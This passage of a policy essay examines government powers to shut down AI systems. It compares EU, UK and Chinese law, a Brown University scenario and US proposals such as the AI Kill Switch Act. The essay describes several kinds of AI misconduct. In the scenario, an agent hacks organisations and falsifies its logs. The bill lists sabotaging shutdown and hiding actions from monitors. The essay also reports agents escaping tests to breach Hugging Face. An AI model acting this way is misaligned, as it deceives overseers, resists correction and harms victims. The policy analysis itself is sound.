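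In the EU, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it has to build a case first and may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. National privacy regulators have moved much faster. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. Restoring the service took far longer, as it did with Fable 5. ChatGPT returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes.

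The UK has no law for shutting down AI, but its ministers could make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. They would have to show that the emergency threatened serious damage and that existing powers were too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even in the pandemic. Most frontier models run abroad, and the regulations could do little about those beyond blocking access from Britain.

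China has done the most to fit AI into its general emergency planning. Its national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside epidemics and sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, which help determine how senior the officials in charge should be. Under 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can order a company to suspend its service, and the cybersecurity law allows the central government to restrict communications across a region during a major security incident. Even before that law existed, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet within hours of riots in July 2009, and they did not fully restore access for ten months.

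That speed would help with a Chinese service running on Chinese computers, but not with Chinese open-weight models that people run elsewhere, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in.

### When the company can't stop it

Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University team that studied emergency power cuts, chose a moderate danger because people might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments labelled as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent falsifies its logs. The original developer can't step in because its licence gives it no control over the adapted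 agent or the machines running it.

The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but might refuse or be impossible to reach. A court order could overcome a refusal, but getting one takes time. Cutting off the network would mean contacting many private companies, and the team considers the legal powers to compel them unsuitable, untested or both. One such power, in a 1934 communications law, lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one.

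The remaining option is to cut off the electricity, which neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do quickly. The team identifies five ways such an order could fail, including not knowing where the agent is running, backup power at the data centre, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the giant training centres. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep the grid working, so using them to disconnect one customer would invite a legal challenge.

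The team considers the courts the realistic route and the grid "at best a weak backstop". This seems right, particularly since the scenario already favours cutting the power by assuming that the agent is on identifiable machines and can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. If the agent could move faster than officials could find it, a power cut would miss it and still cut off the building's other customers.

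They also criticise the 2026 policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. A company that has lost control of its agent cannot carry out an order to stop it, however quickly an official signs the order.

### Four proposals

After the summer's incidents, American politicians and companies proposed several new powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to slow down or shut off a system. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part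 2*.

| Proposal | What would allow the government to act | Who decides | Court review | Duration | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Afterwards | The bill sets no expiry date | In a House committee |
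| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Beforehand | Would depend on the court's order | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws |
| California's recommendations | An emergency, when the company refuses to contain its system | State officials | For the legislature to settle | For the legislature to settle | A blueprint for a bill |
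| Amodei's plan | A risky training run | The federal government | For Congress to settle | Includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | An outline for a bill |

Amodei's plan mostly concerns what a company may train next, so it would do more to prevent an incident than to stop one in progress. The other three could apply to a system already causing harm.

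The Kill Switch Act is the most detailed. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes a power over any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", but the text of the bill requires the secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
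- It unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so the secretary could act while a compounding harm was still small. The order has to be proportionate, and could be as narrow as suspending one account. The company would have to save the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would then verify this, for instance by inspecting the site. Verification is useful because OpenAI's switch failed in September and no one noticed at first.

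However, the bill covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power. If "such technology" means a particular model, then a model released this year would have no revenue from last year, and the bill would not cover it during its first months, when people know least about it. The secretary would update these definitions by rule and could presumably close that gap.

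The AI kill switch bill may not pass this session. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, which should make it easier to reintroduce the bill.

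California's power would be a last resort for when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsom commissioned the recommendations in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). They would also require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). In a fast incident, those procedures may be more useful than the state's power to give orders, because company staff could follow them before state officials heard of the problem. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the plan.

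Congress could also stop California from acting. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI oversight, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

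### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) linked the bill to the breach when the bill appeared, and Broadband Breakfast later pointed out that the testing exclusion might leave the breach uncovered.

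A reasonable counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's servers have left that environment. A court might well accept this. But the bill does not separately define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that everything its agents did was part of the company's test.

The main model involved was also unavailable outside OpenAI, and the bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. The bill would have covered OpenAI for its public products, but possibly not for the system that did the damage. The September escape raises the same doubt, although it happened during training, and the exclusion for testing does not mention training.

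Even a clearer law might not have helped in time. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server had counted, OpenAI would have had from 5 July until 20 July to report it, and 20 July was nine days after the breach of Hugging Face. A government can't order a shutdown until someone in it knows there is something to shut down. California's power would have been no better, because OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing, not refusing to contain them.

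The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies ought to test whether their models will resist a shutdown, and they would test less if every bad result counted as an incident. Congress could still protect this testing by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The agents' first forbidden contact with the internet, in May, would then have counted as an incident.

### Act first, or go to court first?

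The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary act immediately and the company object afterwards. The Next Web reported in October that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The harm done by waiting for a court depends on how quickly the number of victims doubles. Suppose that the agent in the Brown scenario spread from one organisation to 256 in four weeks, doubling every three and a half days. Waiting a day for a judge would add about a fifth to the number of victims, which is tolerable in return for an independent check. If the number doubled every three hours, the same delay would multiply it by 256, and the facts in the application would be badly out of date by the time the judge ruled.

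The main argument for going to a court first is that a government might misuse the power. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an AI system pursuing any unintended goal outside a test seems to qualify, and coding agents do something like that all the time when they take forbidden shortcuts. An administration that wanted to punish a large AI company could probably find a covered incident there most weeks. Stan pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Supporters of any president could have the same concern about a different one.

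Shutting down an AI model for political reasons also raises a free speech objection, because it would silence the people who use the model to read, write and publish, as well as its owner. American courts have long been hostile to orders that stop publication in advance, but they have not settled how far this protects a model's output.

The Kill Switch Act answers only part of the objection that Frazier and Lisa Klaassen raised in the legal publication Lawfare. It specifies who would decide but is vaguer about what they could shut off, since "proportionate" could mean one account or an entire model. Its conditions for acting are also so broad that they do little to define when action is allowed. Narrowing the definition of loss of control to harmful or deliberately concealed behaviour would answer much of this objection without slowing the response.

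Some critics oppose the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring one would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. That is a strong claim, but attackers would certainly have reason to target a switch that can stop a system used by hospitals and utilities. The bill tells the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but doesn't repeat this instruction for emergency orders, where it would matter more.

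Supporters reply that nothing currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, which let a car go fast, and predicted that companies able to control their agents would win more customers. This is a good argument for requiring companies to have a working shutdown switch, but a weaker one for letting anyone else use it. Congress could pass that requirement even if it never agreed on the government's emergency power.

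Anthropic's complaint in June was also mainly about process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor a court-first law would have guaranteed Anthropic that process in June. Unless Congress also limited export controls, an administration that found the new law's conditions inconvenient could keep using those controls instead.

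### How long an order should last

A government that wants permission to stop an AI system on weak evidence should want its orders reviewed quickly, because a fast review limits the harm from a mistaken shutdown. Suppose that a needless shutdown does one unit of harm a day, and that waiting for a court would add 18 units if the danger is real. If a mistaken order stays in place for 18 days, officials should be at least 50% sure that the danger is real before issuing it. If a review reliably catches the mistake within two days, they need to be only 10% sure.

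The Kill Switch Act does poorly on reviewing orders after they are issued. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have another five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The order would stay in force during the secretary's review, and the bill does not make it expire or require officials to review it again. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill does not say when.

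Courts can be much quicker when they treat a case as urgent. On 15 June 1971 a federal judge temporarily stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case went through two lower courts and the Supreme Court, which ruled for the newspaper 15 days later, on 30 June. The Commerce Department took three days longer than that to lift the controls on Fable 5.

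The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations on emergency powers, which include time limits and regular reporting, address the same weakness. England's lockdown regulations of March 2020 already had some time limits. They took effect before Parliament had voted on them, but they needed its approval within 28 days, required the health secretary to review them at least every 21 days, and expired after six months. Those intervals were long for people confined to their homes, and they would be far too long for an AI system that a company could repair over a weekend. But the regulations show that a government can act without prior approval and still be required to justify its actions afterwards.

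For an AI shutdown, the equivalent might be an order that lapses after three days unless a judge extends it. Officials would know the deadline for presenting their evidence, so they would start preparing it as soon as they signed the order. As with an engineer's temporary authority, the agent shouldn't restart automatically when the order ends. The judge could allow a partial restart, with the agent's network access still cut off, while the company and the government argued about the rest.
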